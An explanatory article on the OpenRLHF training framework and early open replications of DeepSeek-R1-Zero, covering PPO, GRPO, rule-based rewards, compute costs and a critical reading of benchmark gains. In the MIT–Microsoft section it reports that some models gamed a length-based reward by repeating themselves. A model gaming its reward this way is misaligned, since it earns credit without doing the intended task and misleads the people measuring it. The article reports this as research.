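# OpenRLHF in open replications of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

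## What OpenRLHF offered when DeepSeek-R1 appeared

OpenRLHF is an open-source framework for training large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Its developers released the code in August 2023, according to the news list on OpenRLHF's package page. The framework was originally for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for making models behave as people prefer.

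On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a description of the method but not the training code, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the result needed other training software. Five days later Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) posted a small-scale replication run on OpenRLHF.

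### The R1-Zero recipe

The replications mostly tried to reproduce a companion model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. People now call this zero RL. The usual practice was to begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites R1-Zero as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning can produce step-by-step reasoning without that first stage. The recipe for the full R1 was longer. It began with some supervised fine-tuning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and ended with training smaller models on the large model's outputs.

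In zero RL the model receives a problem with a known answer, typically in mathematics, and writes several responses. A program then checks each response. This is a rule-based reward, and for R1-Zero the rules covered the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the response. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turns the scores into a training signal by comparing the responses with one another. If there are $G$ responses with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the "advantage" of response $i$ is

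$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four responses and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right response and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

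### One training step

Much of what OpenRLHF does is coordinate other people's software. vLLM, an engine for fast text generation, produces the responses. DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, computes the updates. Its ZeRO method splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer data across GPUs so no single GPU has to hold them all. Ray, a general system for running programs on many machines, assigns GPUs to each job, starts the jobs and moves data between them.

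OpenRLHF loads models in the standard Hugging Face format, which makes it convenient to try the same method on several base models. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenRLHF* that adapting a new model to Nvidia's Megatron, by contrast, takes extensive changes to the source code. OpenRLHF is also fairly small. In a later paper with the same title, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted 8,523 lines of core code, compared with 19,071 for Hugging Face's TRL library.

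The framework's default algorithm was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which is older than GRPO and needs more components. At the start of each training step, vLLM uses the current version of the model being trained, the *actor*, to generate responses, or rollouts, to a batch of prompts. vLLM also records the probability that the actor gave to each token. The developers used batches of 1,024 rollouts in their 2024 test of training stability.

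In classic RLHF, a *reward model* trained on human preferences then gives each prompt and response a single score. Two other models process the same text token by token. The *reference model*, a frozen copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning, is used to compute the KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the actor drifts from this copy. If the actor gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with the coefficient of 0.01 in OpenRLHF's example scripts, the deduction for that token is about 0.007. The *critic* predicts, at each point in the response, how much reward is still to come.

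The system then computes an advantage for each token by a method called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token after the KL deduction. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the critic's predictions and the actual outcome. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, no KL penalty and a reward only at the end, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 0.3 at some token and the response earns a reward of 1, the advantage at that token is +0.7.

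DeepSpeed now updates the actor. For each token PPO takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the new probability to the recorded one and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a recorded probability of 0.10 stops increasing the objective once its probability passes 0.12. DeepSpeed also trains the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns. The 2024 test used mini-batches of 128, so each batch of 1,024 rollouts gave eight updates. OpenRLHF then copies the actor's new weights to vLLM, which uses them to generate the next batch. Copying the weights took between 1% and 2.5% of the total time in the 2024 timings.

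### Which of the four models can go

Classic PPO needs an actor, a critic, a reward model and a reference model, plus vLLM's own copy of the actor. The R1-Zero recipe does not need all of these.

A rule-based reward removes the need for a reward model. GitCode's Chinese tutorial, *SimpleRL-reason 开源项目使用教程*, reproduces the launch script from Zeng and colleagues' project. The script assigns two GPUs each to the actor, the critic and the reference model, and none to a reward model. Training without a KL penalty doesn't need a reference model either. OpenRLHF's current README marks a KL coefficient of zero with the comment "No reference model". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained without the penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

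GRPO frees many GPUs by removing the critic, which occupied as many as the actor at every model size in the 2024 benchmark. However, GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, so a batch of a given size covers fewer problems.

GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, does not seem to have been a ready-made option in OpenRLHF at the time. A copy of the README from about February 2025, held by the scientific software index Ecosyste.ms, lists PPO, REINFORCE++ (PPO's techniques without a critic), RLOO and REINFORCE++-baseline. REINFORCE++-baseline subtracts the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt, which is close to GRPO but not the same. Zeng and colleagues and the Open-Reasoner-Zero team both used PPO, so their runs reproduced R1-Zero's starting point and style of reward with a different algorithm.

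### From a reward model to a reward function

A prompt might ask, "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?", with 210 as the reference answer. One response groups the numbers into ten pairs that each add up to 21, and ends with 210 in a box. Another makes the same ten pairs but wrongly adds each to 20, and ends with 200. A reward function extracts the final answers, compares them with the reference and returns 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. It ignores the reasoning, so a muddled response that reached 210 by luck would also score 1. A correct response that left out the box might score 0, depending on how carefully the extraction code was written.

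In OpenRLHF today, the user writes this check as a Python function, `reward_func`, and gives the trainer the path to the file. The function receives three lists: the full texts (prompt plus response), the prompts alone, and the reference answers, which the code calls labels. In the example, both labels are "210" and the function returns rewards of 1.0 and 0.0. These numbers replace the reward model's outputs. The rest of the training step stays the same, so a framework for learning from human preferences could also do R1-Zero's kind of training.

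Version 0.4.0, from 2024, added support for a remote reward model, according to the release notes on the *Openrlhf* page of Safety, a software-security company. The trainer sends text to a web address and gets scores back. The scores don't have to come from a neural network, so a determined user could have put an answer checker at that address. Version 0.5.8 added the custom Python function, according to the notes on a later copy of the same page.

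Those notes are undated, but the README copy from about February 2025 already describes a cruder form of the feature. The function received the full texts and the prompts but no reference answers, and the example code returned random numbers as a placeholder. To grade mathematics this way, users had to look up the right answer from the text of the prompt. It is unclear whether version 0.5.8 came out before Zeng and colleagues' post of 25 January. They probably did not depend on it, since their project had its own training script.

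### Why long responses are expensive

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. In a 2024 profile of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model on Nvidia A100 GPUs, Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of training time, a figure the developers still quote in the README. Generation took a smaller share when OpenRLHF used vLLM for it, between 47% and 61% depending on model size, as calculated from the stage-by-stage timings in the same paper. The 80% figure is therefore best read as a measure of the problem that vLLM was meant to reduce.

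The developers give higher figures for reasoning models. In the 2025 paper they write that generation often takes over 90% of the runtime, and in an April 2025 post on the vLLM blog they put it at "up to 90%". They give no measurement for either figure. A higher share is still plausible, because reasoning responses can run to thousands of tokens, while the PPO examples in the early 2025 README stopped at 1,024.

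There is better evidence in the timings that Hu and colleagues published in 2025 for one training step on eight H200 GPUs, at different limits on response length:

| Model size | Limit of 1K tokens | Limit of 8K tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 14.9 s | 113.0 s | 7.6× |
| 7B | 16.0 s | 226.4 s | 14.2× |
| 14B | 25.5 s | 328.6 s | 12.9× |

For the two larger models, raising the limit eightfold made steps take well over eight times as long. These timings cover whole steps, not just generation, and come from version 0.8.5, which is newer than any version the first replicators had.

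Uneven response lengths slow synchronous training further, because no update can start until the last response in the batch is complete. vLLM can fill a free slot with the next waiting prompt, but near the end of a batch no prompts are left, and a single response that runs to the length limit can leave most of the hardware idle. OpenRLHF added asynchronous training, in which generation continues during updates, in version 0.8.0 in May 2025.

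Memory is the other constraint. During generation the GPU stores "keys" and "values", intermediate results that the model needs to refer back to earlier tokens. For LLaMA2 7B at 16-bit precision, they take up about half a megabyte per token, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs roughly half a gigabyte and one of 8,000 needs roughly 4 gigabytes. Newer models often store less per token, but the total still grows in proportion to length. Fewer long responses fit on a GPU at once, and small batches leave some of its computing capacity unused. vLLM helps mainly by allocating this memory in small blocks as a response grows, which cuts the waste to under 4%.

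### Placement, packing and ring attention

OpenRLHF's original design, *separate placement*, puts each model on its own GPUs. In the 2024 benchmark, a 7B run on 16 GPUs used four for the actor, four for the critic, two each for the reference and reward models, and four for vLLM. This leaves plenty of memory for generation, but the actor's training GPUs are idle while vLLM generates text.

*Co-location* runs generation and training in turn on the same GPUs. In 2024 the developers argued against sharing GPUs among all the models because it left too little memory for large generation batches, but they added co-location in version 0.5.8, the release that also introduced the reward function. The same release added a setting that puts vLLM to sleep between turns. In early 2025 they advised using co-location when the model and context length were small, and turning it off if memory ran out. That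 advice is hard to apply to long reasoning, where idle GPUs waste the most capacity but memory is also tightest.

*Sample packing* reduces padding when responses differ in length during training. Responses of 200, 300, 500 and 3,000 tokens would normally take up 3,000 positions each, and two thirds of the 12,000 total would be padding. Packing lays the responses end to end in 4,000 positions and keeps them from influencing one another. OpenRLHF added packing for PPO in version 0.4.4, in 2024. The release notes report a gain of 1.5 to 2 times but don't describe the test.

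*Ring attention* handles sequences too long for one GPU. Each GPU holds one stretch of the text and passes its keys and values around a ring until every GPU has received those of every stretch. The 2025 paper presents it as a tool for reinforcement learning on long reasoning, but in the README of about February 2025 it appears only with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not in the PPO commands. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses and generates no text during training.

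## January 2025: SimpleRL-Zero trains a 7B model on 8,000 problems

On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) led by Junxian He published the training code for its replication and a blog post, *7B Model and 8K Examples*, about the resulting model, SimpleRL-Zero. Zeng and colleagues write that they had done many of the experiments before DeepSeek released R1 and had arrived at a similar method on their own. That probably explains why HKUST used PPO while DeepSeek used GRPO, the main difference between the two projects.

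DeepSeek had shown that zero RL worked on a base model with 671 billion parameters. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model about a hundredth of that size, or how many training problems it would need.

### The training set-up

The group started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained it on about 8,000 problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5.

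GitCode's tutorial reproduces a level 5 problem from the training data. The task is to find $p + q$, where $p - \sqrt{q}$ is the smaller solution of $\sqrt[3]{x} + \sqrt[3]{20-x} = 2$. That solution is $10 - \sqrt{108}$, so the reference answer is 118. The prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The tutorial also contains a sample reward function that adds a bonus for each reasoning step, to show users how to write their own. HKUST did not use it to train SimpleRL-Zero.

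The model wrote eight responses to each problem, or about 64,000 in one pass through the data. With PPO, a problem that the model got right all eight times can still affect training if the critic predicted a lower score, whereas with GRPO it would have provided no learning signal.

The project's single-machine script sets the KL coefficient to 0.01 and limits responses to 3,000 tokens, which is short by the standards of later reasoning models. The actor and reference model share two GPUs, so the whole run, including vLLM, fits on six GPUs. The tutorial lists six A100s as the untested minimum. It recommends 32 A100s, with a training time of about a day and a half, and estimates two to three days on eight.

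### Results against the controls

Zeng and colleagues tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks, giving it one scored attempt at each problem. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base + supervised fine-tuning | Alibaba's Instruct version | PRIME | SimpleRL-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
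| MATH-500 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 22.5 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 12.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 33.5 | 39.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.4 | 19.6 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Average | 30.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 18.6 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems lowered it by 3.7, so exposure to the problems can't explain the improvement. The one exception is Minerva Math, where fine-tuning raised the base model's score to 32.7, close to SimpleRL-Zero's 33.5. Much of the gain on that benchmark may therefore come from something simpler than better reasoning, such as learning the expected answer format.

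PRIME, another reinforcement learning project, started from the same base model. It used 230,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 problems for reinforcement learning, nearly 50 times as much data as SimpleRL-Zero, and reached practically the same average score. Alibaba's Instruct version used 2.5 million fine-tuning examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and scored lower. These counts exclude pretraining, though. All three models started with whatever mathematics Alibaba had trained into the base model, and SimpleRL-Zero relied on it most.

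The comparison with PRIME is also imprecise. The average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, so a single AIME problem moves it by about 0.67 points, several times the gap between the two models. The AMC row also seems to mix two versions of the test. The scores for HKUST's models and the base model are all multiples of 2.5, as they would be on a set of 40 problems. PRIME's 57.8 and the Instruct model's 50.6 instead match 48 and 42 correct answers out of 83.

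SimpleRL, in the last column, is a separate model that does not count as zero RL because the group fine-tuned the base model before reinforcement learning. They used long worked solutions to the same 8,000 problems, a warm-up similar to the one DeepSeek used for the full R1. SimpleRL did better than SimpleRL-Zero on three benchmarks, tied on AMC, and did worse on AIME by two problems.

### Why responses became shorter and then longer

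During SimpleRL-Zero's training, the average response length fell at first and then rose. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to the base model's tendency to mix ordinary language with program code, which made its responses long and which training quickly discouraged. The training loop did not run code, so a program in the response mostly used up tokens, and under a 3,000-token limit it probably made the model more likely to run out of space before giving an answer.

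After the model switched to plain written solutions, its responses grew steadily longer. The group reports self-reflection in the responses after only a few training steps and compares it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's paper, where R1-Zero stopped to reconsider its own work.

The group's later work makes this part of the result look weaker. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only one whose responses did not become notably longer. Most of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models wrote longer responses but did not reflect on their work more often, and they had already shown some checking and backtracking before training. In *SimpleRL*, a set of slides from April 2025, the group calls response length a superficial metric and points out that almost all open replications of R1 used Qwen models, which it describes as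 "kinda special".

### How much the model improved

SimpleRL-Zero's most striking score is 33.3% on AIME 2024, twice the base model's. In absolute terms the model solved 10 problems out of 30 and the base model solved 5. The standard error of a score of 10 out of 30 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.333 \times 0.667}{30}} \approx 0.086$$

or almost 9 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gain of 16.7 is only about one and a half standard errors. Such a gain could easily be luck.

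SimpleRL-Zero's gain on AIME probably isn't all luck, because the group later found a large gain when it tested with many more attempts. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the same base model, trained with GRPO, scored 40.0 on AIME in a single run and 24.0 when averaged over 32 runs. The untrained model scored 13.3 in a single run and 8.6 on average, so averaging cut the gain from about 27 points to about 15. This was a different training run, so it doesn't show what SimpleRL-Zero would have averaged, but SimpleRL-Zero's score of 33.3 is quite likely too high.

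The model's score before training is uncertain too. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), who were developing a rival method called PURE, tested the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five benchmarks and got an average of 39.5, compared with HKUST's 30.2. On MATH-500, the same weights scored 71.8 in their test, 52.4 in HKUST's January test and 63.6 in SimpleRL-Zoo. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so its score depends heavily on the prompt, the method for choosing each token, and how readily the grading code accepts answers in the wrong format.

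With the PURE baseline, the average gain falls from 18.6 points to 9.3, and its composition changes:

| Benchmark | Gain over HKUST's baseline | Gain over the PURE baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH-500 | 24.8 | 5.4 |
| AMC | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Minerva Math | 20.6 | 3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.2 | 2.5 |

Most of the remaining gain comes from six extra problems solved on each of AIME and AMC. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to SimpleRL-Zero, whose score might also have risen under the other team's procedure. Still, a good part of the published gain seems to come from HKUST's test understating what the base model could already do.

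### Whether Qwen2.5 had already seen the test

MATH-500 is large enough to keep random error small, with a standard error of about 2 points at SimpleRL-Zero's score. The larger concern is that the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining data may have included the problems and their solutions.

In one published test, Qwen2.5-7B received only the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem. The full problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$-th power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, continued the same opening with a different question about divisors. A model is very unlikely to guess $2^{24}$ from a generic opening unless it has seen the problem before.

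A single example doesn't show how much of the benchmark Qwen2.5 had memorized, and this one comes from the general 7B model, not the mathematical one that HKUST used. Memorization alone also can't explain the gain, because the base model had already memorized the same material before training. But reinforcement learning could have made the model better either at working out answers or at retrieving memorized solutions, and a higher MATH-500 score doesn't show which. AIME 2024 problems could also have been memorized, since the competition took place early in 2024, months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5.

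HKUST's experiments had no control in which the reward was uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues ran one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO. Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. SimpleRL-Zero gained 24.8 points on the same benchmark. The algorithms and set-ups differ, so subtracting the random-reward gain from SimpleRL-Zero's doesn't show how much SimpleRL-Zero learned. But if random rewards can produce most of a gain this large, the gain is poor evidence that the model learned mathematics from its 8,000 problems. More likely, training mostly brought out abilities, and perhaps memories, that the base model already had.

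This matters less for OpenRLHF than for claims about reasoning. HKUST showed that a university group could run R1-Zero-style training with modified open-source code and a few dozen GPUs, and that scores rose when it did. The run provides much less evidence on whether zero RL creates new reasoning ability in small models.

### A second early use, at MIT and Microsoft

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) used OpenRLHF's PPO implementation for a related experiment. The team, from MIT, Cornell, the University of Washington and Microsoft, describes the work as concurrent with R1's report, not as a replication. The experiment was not zero RL because it used instruction-tuned models rather than base models.

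The main difference was in the reward. For a prompt $q$ and a response $o$, it was

$$R(q,o) = 0.8 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.2 \cdot R_{\text{ex}}(q,o)$$

where $R_{\text{ex}}$ is an "exploration" reward that ignores correctness. In the simplest version $R_{\text{ex}} = -C/|o|$, with $|o|$ the number of tokens and $C$ a positive constant. If $C$ were 100, a response of 500 tokens would have an exploration reward of −0.2 and one of 1,000 tokens would have −0.1, so longer responses score better but each extra token matters less.

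Ye and colleagues wanted the length reward partly to offset the KL penalty, which accumulates over the tokens of a response and so tends to reduce the reward more for long responses. However, some models learned to collect the length reward by repeating themselves. The alternative was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each response for effort and creativity.

With a reward for correctness alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses did not get longer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got longer in mathematics but not in programming. Adding the length reward produced longer responses in all of these cases, along with some backtracking and checking. This is another sign that results from Qwen models on mathematics may not carry over to other models, or even to the same model on other tasks.

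The headline result is the Llama model's rise from 50.6 to 73.4 on MATH-500. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, which brought the score to 70.2. PPO with the GPT-4o grader added the last 3.2 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had no such fine-tuning, and PPO raised its AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 23.3. This is a gain of three problems, from four to seven, which is even smaller than SimpleRL-Zero's.

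### Logic-RL and PRIME

OpenRLHF's news list names the HKUST and MIT–Microsoft projects as users of the framework. A February 2025 entry also cites Logic-RL, another project on reasoning with rule-based rewards, and PRIME, whose model appears in HKUST's table, but only as evidence that REINFORCE++ is more stable than GRPO and faster than PPO. Other frameworks can also implement REINFORCE++, so the entry doesn't show that either project was built on OpenRLHF.

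## February to June 2025: Open-Reasoner-Zero extends the method to 32B parameters

On 18 February 2025, researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University released Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a group of models trained by zero RL, along with the training code and data. The larger of the first two models has 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as SimpleRL-Zero. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller test of its own recipe, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. This allowed a direct comparison with DeepSeek, which SimpleRL-Zero had not offered. (Jingcheng Hu, the first author of the ORZ paper, is a different person from Jian Hu, the first author of the OpenRLHF papers.)

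### A new trainer on OpenRLHF's foundations

The team built its framework on OpenRLHF, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray, but designed its trainer around a *single controller*, one program that runs the whole training loop in order and sends each job to the GPUs. In the alternative design, groups of worker processes run their own copies of the loop and must stay synchronized. A single controller lets researchers change the algorithm in one place, but it can become a bottleneck when it handles thousands of long responses. OpenRLHF later moved to a single controller too.

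ORZ also uses co-location, which makes GPU memory tight. Training with the Adam optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a 32B actor and the same again for a critic of that size. ORZ therefore moves the models it is training out of GPU memory while vLLM generates text, and loads them back afterward. The transfers take time, but they free memory for long responses.

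ORZ is better described as a new codebase that borrows from OpenRLHF than as a fork of it. A fork usually keeps the original's structure and changes some parts. ORZ has its own training loop, and its users run each experiment directly as a Python program, whereas OpenRLHF's users pass a long list of options to a standard command. OpenRLHF's contribution was a working starting point for connecting the other tools.

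By the later releases, the instructions specified 16 machines to train the 32B model and four to train the 7B. The smallest model, at 0.5B, could train on a single GPU.

### A reward of 1 or 0

The recipe is simpler than DeepSeek's. A program extracts the text between two answer tags and compares it with the reference answer. The response gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The recipe omits DeepSeek's separate reward for layout and has no KL penalty.

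Hu and colleagues argue that the simple reward leaves the model no room to exploit the scoring rules. They found that even the base model often used the right format, and that with training it soon did so almost always. But the reward still depends indirectly on format, because a correct answer outside the tags scores 0. The prompt also explains the tags and supplies the opening reasoning tag, so the model has less to learn.

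At each step, the actor generates 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 rollouts in total. The trainer uses all of them for a single actor update, while the critic gets 12 updates on smaller portions of the batch. The critic starts as a copy of the base model with a randomly initialized output layer, so it needs to learn quickly, and its learning rate is five times the actor's.

With only one actor update per batch, PPO's clipping has almost no effect. The actor has not changed since it generated the responses, so the ratio $\rho_t$ of new to recorded probability is 1, apart from small numerical differences, and well inside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. PPO then becomes essentially a simple policy gradient with a critic, where each token's probability moves in proportion to its advantage.

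The paper doesn't state the maximum response length, which affects how much compute each training step takes and limits how long responses can grow.

### Why the advantage reduces to reward minus prediction

ORZ's most important setting is in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the terms $\delta_t$ from a given token onward, weighted by powers of $\gamma\lambda$. Each of these terms, called a temporal-difference error, measures how much the outlook changed after one token. ORZ sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so every later error counts equally. For a response of $T$ tokens, the sum then splits in two:

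$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} r_{t+l} + \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \big(V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

The only reward is the final one, $R$, so the first sum is $R$. In the second, each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. That leaves $V(s_T) - V(s_t)$. Nothing remains to be earned after the response ends, so $V(s_T) = 0$ and

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

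If the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 for the four tokens of a correct response, the errors are +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and, at the end, 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. They add up to +0.5, which is 1 minus the first prediction. The advantage at the second token is −0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = +0.4, or 1 minus 0.6.

The critic's training target also simplifies to $R$ at every token, so the critic learns to estimate the chance that the response will be correct.

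With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice in other uses of PPO, an error 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.006. At 1,000 tokens the weight is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The final reward then has practically no direct influence on the start of a long response, and can affect the early tokens only through the critic, whose predictions are poor at first.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the advantage estimates noisy, since each token's advantage depends on everything that happens later in the response. Hu and colleagues argue that large batches average out much of this noise. They keep $\gamma$ at 1 because discounting would push the model to finish early. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 1,000 tokens away would count for only 37% of its full value.

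A ByteDance team reached a similar diagnosis after finding that standard PPO fails on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to a badly initialized critic and the decay of the reward signal. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the decay. The ByteDance team pretrained the critic and computed GAE separately for the actor and the critic. A later method, VAPO, instead adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response, as the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) explains. ORZ's result contradicts ByteDance's less than ORZ's phrase "vanilla PPO" suggests, because PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings.

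### Tests of lambda, the KL penalty and data size

The team tested this choice in ablations that changed one part of the recipe at a time, and the results support it. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward rose quickly and then kept growing. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it rose much more slowly, and response length collapsed. The comparison covered about 200 steps, with responses of roughly a thousand tokens, so it tests only early training. If the argument from decay is right, the difference should be even larger for longer responses.

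The team compared 7B runs with no KL penalty, a penalty subtracted from the reward, and a penalty added to the training loss. The run without a penalty learned fastest and produced the longest responses. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the actor close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. There was less reason to use one here because an answer checker doesn't have that limitation. DeepSeek did use a weak KL penalty for its 32B run, with a coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps.

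In the test of data size, the run on ORZ's 57,000 problems kept improving, while the run on 7,500 problems from MATH leveled off early. About 600 steps at 128 problems per step amounts to about ten passes through the smaller set but only one and a third through the larger one. The smaller set is also less varied, so the test doesn't separate the effect of having more problems from the effect of having more varied ones.

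ORZ's need for more data than SimpleRL-Zero's 8,000 problems may be partly a result of its R1-style prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on several problem sets, including ORZ's 57,000. With an R1-style prompt, which this base model handled badly, narrow sets led to lower final scores. With Qwen's own mathematics prompt, the best final score came from 8,000 grade-school problems. Liu and colleagues think a badly matched prompt damages abilities that training then has to rebuild. ORZ used different base models, however, so the same effect may not apply.

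In a smaller ablation that ran for only 100 steps, adding Chinese problems to the English ones made training less stable and lowered the final reward.

### The critic and repetitive text

Hu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO mainly because PPO uses a critic. When they tried GRPO in the 7B set-up, training collapsed at around step 240. The reward became unstable, and soon nearly all the responses repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. PPO remained stable throughout the comparison of about 400 steps.

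One of the paper's examples asks for the expected number of neighboring red–black pairs when someone deals a 52-card deck in a circle. The model correctly worked out 1352/51, then kept repeating the fraction. The critic's predictions were lower for repetitive text like this than for coherent text.

To see how this affected training, the team compared the average advantage PPO gave to tokens after the first clear repetition in a response with the average GRPO would have given them. PPO's was lower at most training steps, so PPO discouraged the repetition more strongly. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Hu and colleagues give this as a reason for PPO's stability.

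The measurement is useful, but the team's explanation conflicts with the advantage formula, $R - V(s_t)$. The team says the critic detects repetition, assigns it a low value, and so penalizes it more, but a lower value makes the advantage *higher*. Suppose a response that will fail starts to repeat itself and the critic's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Tokens before the fall have an advantage of −0.5 and tokens after it have −0.1, so the repeated text gets the weaker penalty. The team also rescales advantages across the whole batch, which might account for the lower average. Many repetitions may also start well before the critic's prediction falls.

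One collapse also does not show that GRPO is generally unstable, and HKUST later used it to train ten base models in SimpleRL-Zoo. ORZ provides good evidence that PPO with a critic works at this scale, but weaker evidence that the critic is necessary.

### Results at 32B

The table compares ORZ-32B with DeepSeek's model and with DAPO-Qwen-32B, another zero-RL model trained from the same base. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The DAPO scores come from the ORZ team's own test of the published weights.

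| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | ORZ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 16.0 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues describe ORZ's performance as superior to DeepSeek's, but the result is fairly read as a tie. ORZ leads by a third of a problem on AIME 2024, three problems on MATH-500 and one question on GPQA Diamond. The standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.5 on GPQA Diamond, larger than ORZ's lead on either. DeepSeek's scores also come from its own tests, which may have used different prompts or grading.

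A tie is still a substantial result. The team averaged its scores over 16 responses to each problem, so luck affects them much less than it affects SimpleRL-Zero's scores, which came from single attempts. The doubts about whether Qwen2.5's training data included the benchmarks apply here too, but they matter less for the comparison with DeepSeek because both models started from the same weights.

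DAPO's low scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are a poor measure of its reasoning. Its developers had converted every training answer to a whole number, and the ORZ team noticed that the model tended to answer even multiple-choice questions with whole numbers. A similar problem probably affects the smallest ORZ models. On GPQA Diamond, the 0.5B model scored 12.1% and the 1.5B model 16.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, probably because many responses contained no usable answer.

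ORZ-32B also improved on subjects outside its training data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 74.4, compared with 55.1 for the base model and 69.2 for Alibaba's Instruct version. Part of the gain over the base model may again come from learning the expected answer format, but that can't easily explain the lead over the Instruct version.

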